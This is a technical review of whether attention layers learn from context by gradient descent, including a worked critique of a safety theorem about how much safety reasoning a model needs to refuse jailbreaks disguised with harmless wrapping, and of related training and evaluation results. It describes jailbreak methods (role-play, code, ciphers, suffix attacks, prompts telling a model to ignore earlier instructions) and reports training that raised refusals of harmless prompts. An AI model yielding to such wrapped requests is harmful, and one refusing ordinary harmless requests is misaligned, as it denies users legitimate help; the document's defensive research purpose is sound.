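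Von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained models as "mesa-optimizers". A mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer, is a trained model that itself searches for whatever best meets some objective. In their experiments, the objective is the squared error on the examples in the prompt, and the search takes one step per layer. The experiments give no evidence about whether a model could acquire goals that extend beyond its prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Their models learned only regression, so tests on pretrained language models are needed to find out whether they do anything similar.

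### Putting the softmax back

One softmax head cannot reproduce the gradient step exactly, because its weights are all positive and sum to one. In experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, a layer with one softmax head performed clearly worse than one step of gradient descent, and a layer with two heads came close. As explained earlier, small scores give token i a weight of about (1 + sᵢ − s̄)/n, where s̄ is the average score. A second head with the opposite scores has weights of about (1 − sᵢ + s̄)/n. Subtracting the second head's weights from the first's gives 2(sᵢ − s̄)/n, which is linear in the scores. The trained heads combined in roughly this way. Because the result is still divided by n, two softmax heads approximate the averaged step, not the summed one.

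Softmax also helped to put the tokens in the right format. The construction needs x and y in the same token, but in text a question and its answer occupy different tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues gave a two-layer model x and y in separate tokens, its error matched that of one gradient descent step. The first layer appeared to copy each label into the token of its input, and the second took the step. They could not train this model with linear attention in the first layer, so they used softmax there.

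Language models choose among discrete tokens, so classification resembles their training more closely than regression does. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax &gt; Linear*, gave one-layer models 100 labelled points in five classes, where each class covers a region of a sphere. A trained linear layer again behaved like one step of gradient descent, this time on cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classification. Softmax attention can take a different kind of step, in which the influence of example i depends on its distance from the query. For inputs of length one,

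$$e^{\,x_i\cdot x_q/\sigma^2}=e^{1/\sigma^2}\,e^{-\lVert x_i-x_q\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

so nearby examples count most, and σ sets how quickly their influence fades with distance. The division by the total acts like a variable step size, which shrinks when many examples lie close to the query.

Most trained softmax layers followed this procedure and adjusted σ to the task. Some did the opposite, attending to the most distant examples and ruling out their labels. The linear layers performed poorly on classes that cover a small region. Even if the query point appeared in the prompt with its correct label, many moderately close points from another class could outweigh it. A single decisive example can count for much more under softmax than under linear attention. Fixing σ at an unsuitable value removed much of the softmax layer's advantage. Keeping the best σ but fixing the step size left accuracy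 about the same and made the model less confident in its answers.

Most of this theory also assumes that the examples in a prompt are independent, which words in a text are not. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, calculate the effect for an averaging linear attention model with large inputs and long prompts. If the examples are correlated with one another but not with the query, a prompt of length ℓ works as well as a shorter prompt of independent examples, with length

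$$\ell_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

Here ρ is the variance of the label noise, and k₂ is the sum of an example's squared correlations with every example in the prompt, including itself, averaged over the prompt. Independent examples give k₂ = 1. If every example appears twice, k₂ = 2, and without label noise the effective length is half the actual length, as expected for a layer that averages. If correlations fade over about five positions, k₂ is about 5, and 100 noiseless examples are equivalent to about 20 independent ones.

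When the query is also correlated with the examples, errors fall modestly for linear attention and much more for softmax attention, which can concentrate on the examples most informative about the current query. Letey, Lu and colleagues conclude that the linear theory does not capture this advantage. This omission is serious if the theory is applied to language, because the next word of a text usually depends on the words before it.

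Other predictions of the linear model do hold for non-linear transformers. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) uses linear attention to derive a measure of how badly the training tasks match the test tasks. In the linear model, adding more distinct training tasks can increase the error if those tasks match the test tasks poorly. The same measure predicted the errors of non-linear transformers trained on regression, so the softmax seems to affect the average error under a given mixture of tasks less than it affects the response to a single prompt.

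### Similarities in training

Ahn, Yun and colleagues argue that linear attention is a realistic abstraction for studying how transformers train. They looked for Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent and several other traits that earlier researchers had measured in full transformers, including heavy-tailed gradient noise. Training estimates the gradient from a random batch of data, and in transformers extreme errors in this estimate are more common than a Gaussian distribution would predict. The three-layer linear model showed the same pattern.

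Another trait is that the error surface curves more unevenly along the path of training under plain gradient descent than under Adam. Researchers measure this unevenness by dividing the largest curvature by the median curvature at points along the path. In three layers of a full transformer, earlier researchers found that this ratio was 1.4 to 3.5 times as high under gradient descent as under Adam. In the linear models it was 1.6 to 9.6 times as high, although the largest figures varied a lot between runs. The gap between the two optimisers also grew as Ahn, Yun and colleagues added layers.

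Some researchers had suggested that Adam does better because it copes with heavy-tailed noise. Ahn, Yun and colleagues tested this in the simple setting by replacing the inputs with ones that have no extreme values, which made the gradient noise much less heavy-tailed. Both optimisers became faster, but Adam's relative advantage did not noticeably shrink, so heavy-tailed noise is probably not the only cause. In an earlier experiment on full transformers, Adam also kept its advantage when every step used all the data, which removes this noise.

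The resemblance is therefore more than superficial, but it has limits. At least one of the shared traits, that curvature tends to rise with gradient size, also occurs in other kinds of neural network, so it is weak evidence of a special similarity to transformers. Ahn, Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their findings lack a solid theoretical foundation and that linear regression may not capture the relevant features of language data. They also found that linear attention learns the regression task much faster than softmax attention does, so even their training differs when the task suits one of them better.

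## A safety theorem built on linear attention, worked through

According to the theorem of Wei and colleagues, a model needs a number of safety-related reasoning steps that grows at least in proportion to k, the number of harmless concepts wrapped around a harmful one. The proof is about half a page of algebra, so readers can easily check which assumptions the result depends on.

### The premises

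Every concept is a vector of length one, and all the concepts are orthogonal. The vector c₀ stands for a harmful goal, such as building a bomb. The vectors c₁ to cₖ stand for harmless wrapping, such as a role-play setting or a request to write code. The prompt is the average of all of them:

$$x_0=\frac{1}{k+1}\,(c_0+c_1+\dots+c_k)$$

The model has a safety vector w. The dot product of w with the harmful concept is δ, which is between 0 and 1, and its dot product with every harmless concept is zero. The dot product of w with the whole prompt is the prompt's safety score, and the model refuses if this score is at least δ. A bare harmful request scores exactly δ, so the model refuses it. A wrapped request scores only δ/(k+1), because the harmless concepts dilute the harmful one. Without reasoning, a single harmless concept is therefore enough to make the model comply.

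Before answering, the model writes a chain of reasoning steps. Wei and colleagues represent each step as a pair (x, y) of a concept and a judgement, where y = 1 means refusal. They assume that t of these steps, the safety steps, pair the harmful concept with the correct judgement, so that x = c₀ and y = 1. The other steps deal with the task, and the proof does not use them.

The pairs have the same form as the examples in a regression prompt, so a linear attention layer can take a step of gradient descent on them. In the proof, this step changes w.

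### The proof

At first, w gives the harmful concept a reading of δ, while each safety step has a judgement of 1, so the error on each safety step is 1 − δ. The t safety steps are identical, and the layer adds up their effects. With step size η, the new safety vector and the prompt's new score are

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\eta\,t\,(1-\delta)\,c_0,\qquad w_{\text{new}}\cdot x_0=\frac{\delta+\eta\,t\,(1-\delta)}{k+1}$$

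The model refuses if this score is at least δ. Multiplying by k + 1 and solving for t gives

$$t\;\ge\;\frac{\delta}{\eta\,(1-\delta)}\;k$$

Suppose the sensitivity δ is 0.2 and the step size η is 0.1. Each safety step then raises the reading of the harmful concept by 0.08, and the condition becomes t ≥ 2.5k. A prompt with four harmless concepts scores 0.2/5 = 0.04 without reasoning. Ten safety steps raise the reading of the harmful concept from 0.2 to 1.0 and the prompt's score to 1.0/5 = 0.2, just enough for a refusal. With 40 harmless concepts, the model needs 100 safety steps.

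The algebra is correct, but the proof differs from its own set-up in two small ways. First, the borrowed attention construction starts from a weight vector of zero, whereas the proof starts from w. If the layer simply added its output to the existing score, each safety step would contribute 0.1 instead of 0.08, and the condition would be t ≥ 2k. Second, Wei and colleagues give the label 0 both to steps that lean towards compliance and to steps with no safety judgement. A step that discusses the harmful goal without judging it therefore has the label 0 and lowers the reading by ηδ, or 0.02, so four such steps cancel one safety step. Neither correction changes the conclusion that t must grow in proportion to k.

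The assumption that every safety step names c₀ matters more. It means the model has already identified the disguised harmful goal, which is arguably the hard part of recognising a jailbreak. The theorem gives the number of times the model must then repeat that judgement, but it does not predict whether the model will write any safety steps at all.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The variations in this table are new calculations, not results from Wei and colleagues. All of them keep δ = 0.2, and all but the softmax version keep η = 0.1. The entries are the smallest number of safety steps that leads to a refusal or, for softmax, the smallest share of all reasoning steps that must be safety steps.

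| Version | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original theorem | 3 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| Repeated gradient steps | 3 | 14 | never | never | never |
| Average over the safety steps | never | never | never | never | never |
| Softmax attention (share of steps) | 12.5% | 18.8% | 20% | 22.7% | 24.8% |
| Concepts that overlap by 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 21 |
| Prompt scaled to length one | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 23 |

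#### Repeated gradient steps

The original proof measures the error once, at the start, and multiplies it by t. Suppose instead that the model takes a separate gradient step for each safety step and measures the error afresh each time. Each step then removes a tenth of the remaining error, and after t steps the reading of the harmful concept is

$$1-0.8\times 0.9^{\,t}$$

To refuse, the model needs a reading of at least 0.2(k + 1). This takes 3 steps of safety reasoning for k = 1, 7 for k = 2 and 14 for k = 3. For k = 4 the reading would have to equal 1, which it approaches but never reaches, so no number of steps is enough.

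The original model can refuse prompts with more wrapping only because its single large step overshoots. Refusal at k = 10 requires a reading of 2.2, although every safety step has a judgement of 1. A second attention layer removes this possibility too, because the reading becomes 1 − 0.8(1 − 0.1t)², which cannot exceed 1. With more than 20 safety steps, the reading falls below its starting value of 0.2, so additional safety reasoning would make the model less likely to refuse.

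#### Averaging instead of summing

As noted earlier, von Oswald and colleagues divide the gradient step by the number of examples. Wei and colleagues leave out this division when they restate the result. If the layer divides by the number of safety steps, t cancels:

$$w_{\text{new}}\cdot c_0=\delta+\frac{\eta}{t}\,t\,(1-\delta)=\delta+\eta\,(1-\delta)=0.28$$

A reading of 0.28 is too low for a refusal even with one harmless concept, since 0.28/2 = 0.14. With a step size of 1, the reading would be 1.0, and a single safety step would be enough for a refusal with up to four harmless concepts.

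#### Softmax attention

Every concept in the prompt has the same dot product with the prompt, 1/(k + 1). If each reasoning step names one of these concepts, and the layer compares the vectors directly, all the matches are equal and softmax gives every step the same weight. The layer's output is then the average of the steps' values. A safety step has a value of 0.8 (its error) and the others have a value of zero. If p is the share of safety steps and the layer adds its output to the score at full strength, the model refuses when

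$$\frac{0.2}{k+1}+0.8\,p\;\ge\;0.2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p\;\ge\;\frac{0.25\,k}{k+1}$$

A 25% share of safety steps is therefore enough for any amount of wrapping. That is 10 safety steps in a chain of 40, and 100 in a chain of 400. The number of safety steps needed still rises if wrapping makes the model reason for longer about harmless matters, but it depends on the length of the chain and not directly on k. The result also depends on the output scale. If the layer multiplied its output by 0.1, the model would never refuse a wrapped prompt.

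A trained softmax layer doesn't have to treat all the steps equally. If one safety step scores 3.5 higher than each of 99 other steps, it gets about a quarter of the total weight, so one safety step is enough as long as the gap stays that large.

#### Overlapping concepts

Now suppose that any two concepts have a dot product of 0.1 and that w points along the harmful one. Each harmless concept then looks slightly harmful to the model, so adding more of them dilutes the score less. The condition becomes

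$$t\;\ge\;\frac{2.25\,k}{1+0.1\,k}$$

The right-hand side never reaches 22.5, so 23 safety steps are enough however much wrapping the prompt contains. After 23 safety steps, the reading of the harmful concept is 2.04, but the overlap also gives every harmless concept a reading of 0.204. A model that reasoned about the harmful concept for this long would therefore also refuse a completely harmless request.

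An overlap with the opposite sign helps the attacker. If each harmless concept has a dot product of −0.1 with the harmful one, ten of them cancel it completely, and no amount of safety reasoning leads to a refusal. The sign and size of these overlaps in real models therefore matter, and a later section covers measurements of them.

#### The length of the prompt vector

Proportional growth also depends on representing the prompt as an average. Transformers normally rescale a token's vector to a standard length before each attention layer. If the prompt vector is rescaled to length one, its dot product with the harmful concept is 1/√(k+1) instead of 1/(k+1), and the condition becomes t ≥ 2.5(√(k+1) − 1). For k = 100, the model then needs 23 safety steps instead of 250.

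In every version, more wrapping makes refusal harder. But every version also assumes that harmless concepts dilute the harmful one, so their shared result is not independent evidence for that assumption. The versions differ on whether safety steps accumulate and whether the number of steps needed grows without limit. A developer would use those parts of the theorem to work out how much safety reasoning a model needs.

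### Safety text in real chains of thought

Wei and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in Qwen-3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. They used harmful prompts from SorryBench, which has versions with and without jailbreaks, and from *Strata-Sword* (2025), which sorts jailbreaks into three levels of complexity. For each group, they measured how much of the chain of thought was about safety, separately for prompts the model refused and prompts it complied with.

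| Prompts | Tokens of thinking | Safety share, complied | Safety share, refused | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SorryBench, plain | 596 | 17.6% | 36.8% | 34% |
| SorryBench, with jailbreaks | 743 | 15.7% | 27.9% | 50% |
| Strata-Sword, level 1 | 371 | 27.2% | 55.1% | 9% |
| Strata-Sword, level 2 | 712 | 18.7% | 41.9% | 36% |
| Strata-Sword, level 3 | 1096 | 6.4% | 24.8% | 58% |

In every row, refusals contain a larger share of safety text. As the prompts become more complex, this share falls and the attack success rate rises. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model fails to scale up its safety reasoning to match the attack.

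However, the theorem is about the number of safety steps, and these figures are shares. Multiplying each share by the length of the thinking gives only a rough number of safety tokens, because the table has one average length for refused and complied prompts together. For refusals, the number is about 200 at level 1, 300 at level 2 and 270 at level 3. If the theorem's condition were the main thing separating refusals from compliance, the number should rise steadily with complexity, and these estimates don't. The softmax variation, in which the share matters, would better fit what Wei and colleagues measured.

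*Strata-Sword* defines the levels by three elements of reasoning complexity, so they are not counts of harmless concepts either. In the version that Wei and colleagues use, level 1 is an explicit request, level 2 is an indirect one such as a role-play, and level 3 involves things like code, ciphers or logical traps. A cipher may add only one concept to a prompt and still make the harmful goal much harder to recognise.

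The method for finding safety text can also count a sentence that only announces a refusal as safety reasoning. Wei and colleagues split the chain of thought at full stops and counted a sentence as safety reasoning if it contained a string from a list that includes "harm", "risk", "avoid", "cannot" and "can't". "I can't help with this" therefore counts. Refusals would contain more of this text even if safety reasoning had no effect on the outcome.

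There is evidence that models often settle on an outcome before they do most of their reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier to predict a model's final decision from its activations at the first token of thinking. Given one prompt the model went on to refuse and one it complied with, the classifier ranked the two correctly 84 to 95% of the time. The text of the first token predicted the decision much less accurately.

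They also cut chains of thought off after the first fifth and had the model write eight final answers from that point. The eight answers usually agreed on whether to refuse. In the minority of chains that wavered between refusing and complying, 71 to 92% of the changes of stance had no statistically significant effect on the final answer. The others nearly always moved the answer toward the new stance, so safety reasoning sometimes affects the answer. But much of the association between safety text and refusal could arise because a model that is already going to refuse writes more about safety.

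### The training method

The theorem led Wei and colleagues to a two-stage training method. In the first stage, the model learns to open its chain of thought with a paragraph about safety. In the training examples, this paragraph has two or three sentences for an explicit request, four to six for an indirect one and at least eight for a complex one. Half of the 800 prompts are harmless, so that the model learns to write the paragraph for every prompt.

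The second stage is reinforcement learning with two rewards. The "risk-aware" reward implements the idea behind the theorem. A copy of the original model acts as a judge, rating the complexity of the prompt and deciding whether the safety paragraph is long and detailed enough for it. The judge's instructions rely heavily on length. For example, a one-sentence question counts as level 1, and safety reasoning at level 3 should be more than eight sentences long. The general reward depends only on whether the final answer refuses harmful requests and helps with harmless ones.

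In the paper's tests, the method cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 62.3% to 7.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 70.9% to 15.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The best competing method reduced it to 16.9% and 20.7%, respectively. Usefulness fell moderately. The larger model answered 90.4% of the harmless but suspicious-looking questions in the XSTest benchmark, down from 99.2%, and its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell from 63.0% to 60.3%.

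Some of the training jailbreaks came from the same collection as the WildJailbreak test, so that test is a poor measure of how the models handle unfamiliar attacks. Wei and colleagues also tried two attacks in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt until one version works. These succeeded 15% and 14% of the time against the trained DeepSeek model, well below the rates for the competing methods. The rates against the small Qwen model were 17% and 19%, and a competing method did slightly better against one of the attacks.

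To find out which parts of the method mattered, Wei and colleagues trained the small Qwen model with some parts removed. The first stage alone cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 70.9% to 36.1%. Adding the second stage lowered the rate to 34.4% with only the risk-aware reward, 22.3% with only the general reward, and 15.8% with both.

The reward for matching safety reasoning to complexity made almost no difference on its own. Added to the general reward, it lowered the rate by a further 6.5 percentage points, which is a useful gain if it holds up in repeated training runs. The first stage also teaches the model to write more about complex prompts, so the theory may have contributed to that improvement. But the experiment did not test a simpler version with safety paragraphs of a fixed length, which might have done equally well.

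The judge's ratings near the end of training are also hard to reconcile with the theorem. It rated only about 22% of the small Qwen model's safety paragraphs as adequate and 76% as too superficial for the prompt, yet the trained model resisted most jailbreaks. The DeepSeek model had 78% of its paragraphs rated adequate and a lower attack success rate. Wei and colleagues point out that the Qwen judges were stricter, and since each model's judge was a copy of that model, these ratings aren't comparable between models.

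### Does the method's success confirm the theorem?

The fall in attack success is only weak evidence for the theorem's explanation, because rival explanations predict it too. The model may have learned from the general reward to refuse, or it may have become more likely to refuse anything resembling the jailbreaks in its training data. Competing methods not based on the theorem also achieved large reductions.

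Results from other models complicate the picture further. Ri and colleagues retrained four models with the method and tested them on harder sets of prompts, both harmful and harmless:

| Model | Complied with harmful prompts, before → after | Refused harmless prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 34.7% | 6.0% → 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 17.7% | 21.2% → 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 55.4% | 38.5% → 53.4% |
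| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 44.0% | 44.9% → 67.5% |

Harmful compliance fell sharply for two models and rose for the other two, and all four refused more harmless prompts. Ri and colleagues did not replicate the original method exactly. They trained for 3 rounds of reinforcement learning instead of 10, used a single Qwen model as the judge throughout, and had to adapt the method to the output formats of Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, the two models that became less safe. They also judged only the final answer, not the chain of thought. Even so, the rise in unnecessary refusals on every model suggests that the training partly teaches a general tendency to refuse. The theorem does not capture this rise, because w gives harmless concepts a score of exactly zero.

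A more direct test would vary the amount of safety reasoning while keeping the model's weights fixed. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *First Token Matters* by forcing two DeepSeek reasoning models to begin their reasoning with a fixed phrase of one to eight tokens, from "Safety" to "Let's think about safety first." A single token cut the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests from 49.2% to 20.1% for the smaller model and from 37.4% to 4.5% for the larger one. Longer phrases did not steadily lower the rates further, and with eight tokens they were 24.6% and 10.5%.

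This doesn't refute the theorem. A one-word opening can lead the model to write many sentences about safety, and the researchers varied only the opening, not the number of safety steps that followed. Most of the requests were also fairly direct. When Yang and colleagues optimised a single opening token for safety, the larger model's attack success rate fell to 2.2% on plain requests, but only from 50.8% to 23.2% on the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak. They suggest that jailbreaks interfere earlier, when the model assesses whether the request is harmful. If so, wrapping a request in a jailbreak does more than dilute a signal that the model can restore by repeating itself.

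Research on the total amount of reasoning is also inconclusive. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which Wei and colleagues cite in support of their view, found that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models became more robust to a set of 35 jailbreaks almost every time they used more computation. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning helped smaller open models resist some attacks, such as instructions hidden in other text, but made them less robust when attackers could see the reasoning. Ri and colleagues found that more thinking made most of the models they tested more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless prompts, but made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both. Unlike the theorem, none of these results separates safety steps from other reasoning.

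The variations above suggest an experiment in which a researcher takes a chain of thought with a fixed number of safety sentences, inserts harmless sentences about the task, and measures how often the model refuses. Under the original theorem, the insertions should make no difference, but if attention averages over the chain, they should make refusals rarer. Repeating the experiment with one, two, four and eight safety sentences, and with different amounts of wrapping, would show whether the number needed for a refusal grows in proportion to the wrapping, levels off or stays the same.

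### An earlier theorem that needs the softmax

Wei and colleagues treat safety judgements as examples to learn from, an idea they took partly from *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which Zeming Wei also co-wrote. But the earlier paper rejects the simplification on which the later theorem depends. It argues that linear regression, which a single head of linear attention can solve, may be too simple a task to capture how standard transformers behave.

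In self-correction, a model answers a question, criticises its answer and tries again. Wang and colleagues represent each attempt as a triple of a query x, a response y and a reward r, which is the critic's rating of the response. The model is never given the correct response, so it has to compare the rewards and move its next response towards the better attempts.

With two attempts, where y₁ has the higher reward, they use a standard formula for preferences, the Bradley–Terry model. It turns the distance of each attempt from the model's current prediction into a probability that the first is preferable. One step of gradient descent on this objective changes the prediction ŷ as follows (for a query of length one):

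$$\hat y\;\leftarrow\;\hat y+2\eta\,\big(y_1-\beta_1y_1-\beta_2y_2\big),\qquad \beta_j=\frac{e^{-\lVert \hat y-y_j\rVert^2}}{e^{-\lVert \hat y-y_1\rVert^2}+e^{-\lVert \hat y-y_2\rVert^2}}$$

The prediction moves towards the better attempt and away from a weighted average of both. If the better attempt is 1, the worse one is −1, and the current prediction is 0, then each attempt has weight ½, so the weighted average is 0. With η = 0.1, the prediction moves to 0.2.

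Two softmax heads can carry out this step. One puts nearly all its weight on the attempt with the highest reward, and the other calculates the weighted average. For N attempts, the construction stacks N − 1 transformer blocks with three heads each. Each block finds the best remaining attempt, and its feed-forward layer masks that attempt so the next block can find the next best. A linear attention layer has difficulty ranking attempts this way because it cannot single out the largest reward.

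Like the gradient-descent construction for regression, this proof establishes that suitable weights exist. Wang and colleagues then trained small transformers on artificial data with up to 20 attempts per query. A 20-layer model with three heads learned the task. Versions without the softmax or without feed-forward layers largely failed, a single-head version did poorly, and a five-layer version did much worse. Adding heads beyond three made little difference, as the construction would suggest. Replacing some of the rewards with random numbers also reduced performance.

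These experiments support the claim that the components matter for ranking tasks. They are weaker evidence that the trained models use the constructed algorithm, because Wang and colleagues compared errors, not weights. A deep network can also fail without the softmax just because it becomes harder to train.

They also tested self-checking on two language models with 7 billion parameters. The model answers a harmful request, answers a question about whether its response was harmful, and then writes a new response. In the best version, the last instruction asks the model to refine its answer in light of the check. For Vicuna, this cut the success rate of computer-generated suffix attacks from 95% to 1%. Against AutoDAN, which produces long, persuasive prompts that can tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, the rate fell from 91% to 29%. Repeating the request after the check, instead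 of asking for a refined answer, lowered the rate only to 88%. For Llama 2, which was safer to begin with, self-checking reduced all these rates to zero.

Extra rounds of checking brought little further benefit. With the simplest version of the method, one round cut the success rate of the suffix attacks on Vicuna to 4%, and two or three rounds cut it to 2%. In a separate test on social bias, performance began to decline after about one round when the model wrote its own criticism, but improved for up to three rounds when the researchers supplied correct criticism. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that build up when the criticism is inaccurate. The theorem of Wei and colleagues cannot account for this effect, because it assumes that every safety judgement is correct.

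## Whether language models learn from context by gradient descent

The safety theorem of Wei and colleagues assumes that a reasoning model takes a step of gradient descent on the judgements in its own chain of thought. A layer of linear attention can do this with suitable weights, and training small models on regression often produces such weights. Language models are trained on ordinary text, so they may do something different. Most tests of the idea compare in-context learning with fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a small set of examples.

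### Attention rewritten as fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that a language model with examples in its prompt implicitly fine-tunes itself. Their argument starts from ordinary training. Suppose gradient descent changes the weights of a linear layer from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW. The change is a sum of terms eᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is a training input and eᵢ is the error signal for that input, scaled by the step size. The updated layer responds to a new input x as follows:

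$$(W_0+\Delta W)\,x=W_0\,x+\sum_i e_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

The last sum is linear attention with x as the query, the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues start from attention and derive a weight change. Without the softmax, the examples in a prompt add Σvᵢ(kᵢ · q) to the attention output, which is the same as applying a weight change Σvᵢkᵢᵀ to the query q. They interpret the value vectors as gradients that the model calculates as it processes the prompt.

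The algebra is correct for linear attention, but it holds for any value vectors. In gradient descent, eᵢ depends on the layer's error on example i, but a value vector need not measure an error. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues chose the value matrix in their construction so that the value vectors would measure errors.

The case that language models learn from context by gradient descent therefore rests on experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets, with up to 32 examples per prompt. They also fine-tuned each model's key and value matrices on the same examples, in the same order, using each example once. Of the queries that each model got wrong without examples but right after fine-tuning, the smaller model answered 85.6% correctly when the examples were in the prompt instead, and the larger model answered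 89.4%.

That overlap is less impressive than it looks, because with in-context learning the smaller model answered most queries correctly anyway, averaging about 75% across the six datasets. The queries that fine-tuning corrects are also probably easier than average. On the sentiment dataset SST2, the model with in-context learning correctly answered 91.8% of the queries that fine-tuning corrected and 92.7% of all queries. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on SST2 only from 70.5% to 73.9%, so the two procedures had very different effects.

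Dai and colleagues also checked whether the prompt and fine-tuning shift the output of each attention layer in the same direction. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger one, compared with almost zero for random changes.

### What the construction implies about the weights

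*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses. The stronger is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for any well-defined task and any weights that result from ordinary pretraining. The weaker is that, for a given task, there exist weights that make the two equivalent. The two methods are equivalent if, for every query, the model with examples in its prompt gives the same output as the model without them after gradient descent has updated all or part of it.

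The existence proofs support only the weaker hypothesis. The experiments on small transformers don't establish the stronger one either, because those models were trained on the same kind of prompt they were tested on, a list of (x, y) pairs, and text from the internet has no such fixed format. The tasks also differ. In a regression prompt, the examples are the only source of information about the hidden vector w. If a prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with "Germany", a language model has already learned the answer in pretraining, so the examples only have to show what kind of answer is wanted.

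Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. LLaMA's token vectors have 4,096 entries. If x and y each need that many, the constructed key and query matrices have 8,192 rows and columns, with 4,096 ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so more than 99.99% of their entries are zero. The value matrix would be about 75% zeros. Real weights are almost never exactly zero, so the researchers counted entries below a small threshold and found far fewer than the construction requires.

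This rules out those exact matrices, but dense matrices could still carry out exactly the same gradient step. Rotating all the token vectors and adjusting the weight matrices to match fills the matrices with non-zero numbers but leaves every dot product unchanged. A better test would use properties that rotation doesn't change, such as how many independent directions the key matrix preserves.

A similar problem affects Shen and colleagues' observation about GPT-J, another language model. During part of its training, its in-context accuracy on a news classification task barely changed while its weights kept changing. They conclude that in-context learning doesn't depend on one setting of the weights. But many settings can implement the same algorithm, so the result doesn't show which algorithm the model uses.

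### The order of the examples

One theoretical argument against equating in-context learning with gradient descent is based on the order of the examples. Basic, full-batch gradient descent averages the gradients of all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. Language models can give different answers when the same examples appear in a different order, so their in-context learning can't be equivalent to full-batch gradient descent.

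The argument doesn't cover methods that process examples one at a time, because these can also depend on order. The construction of Akyürek and colleagues works this way, as does the fine-tuning that Dai and colleagues used for comparison. Shen and colleagues tested two such methods, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. They gave LLaMA-7B eight news examples in ten orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The variation was considerably larger for in-context learning than for either method. This is evidence against the model using either one, though it might use another method that is more sensitive to order.

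Even the construction of von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues becomes sensitive to the order of examples in a language model, where each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. Suppose two examples have the same input, x = 1, with labels 2 and 0, the query is also 1, and the step size is 0.5. If the examples can use information from each other, two layers predict 1 in either order. Under the language model's restriction, two layers predict 1 when the label 2 comes first and 1.5 when it comes second. So sensitivity to order rules out exact full-batch gradient descent, but not every procedure built from similar steps.

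It is a more direct problem for the theorem of Wei and colleagues. In the theorem, the effect of safety steps in a chain of thought depends on their number but not their position, so ten safety sentences should have the same effect at the beginning as at the end.

### Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the same examples

Shen and colleagues then directly compared learning from context with fine-tuning. They either gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight examples in its prompt or fine-tuned it on the same examples for up to 200 passes. In some versions they fine-tuned the whole model, and in others only the value matrix of a single middle or deep layer, where a small internal regression model might be. The four datasets covered news topics (AGNews), sentiment (SST-2) and whether one sentence follows from another (CB and RTE).

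In most settings, in-context learning was more accurate. They also compared the ten tokens that each version of the model considered most likely to come next. These lists had less in common between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning needed many more examples to reach an accuracy comparable to that of in-context learning:

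| Dataset | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompted model may recognise the task and use what it learned in training, instead of learning from the examples as gradient descent does.

These results are strong evidence that examples in a prompt do not work like ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. They are weaker evidence against a small regression procedure hidden in the activations. A model that trains for 200 passes on eight examples will probably overfit, while the construction takes only one step per layer. Shen and colleagues also could not test every part of the model that might contain such a procedure. Low overlap is not enough to show that two models learned by different algorithms, because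 most pairs of models fine-tuned by gradient descent, with different learning rates and run lengths, also had little overlap with each other. Shen and colleagues describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

### Similarity scores that untrained models can match

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) reports a flaw in the similarity scores used by Dai and colleagues, who rescaled each attention output to length one before calculating how much it changed. After this rescaling, even two unrelated random changes can look similar.

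To see why, let z be the output without examples, and add two random vectors r and r′, each with a squared length of 3|z|². Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular to each other and to z, so both sums have length 2|z|. The first measured change is then

$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}=\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}$$

and the second is the same with r′ in place of r. Both contain −z, which gives them a cosine similarity of ¼. That is higher than the average of either of Dai and colleagues' models. Without the rescaling, the similarity of r and r′ is zero, as it should be. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, removing the rescaling lowered the average score from 0.187 to 0.102.

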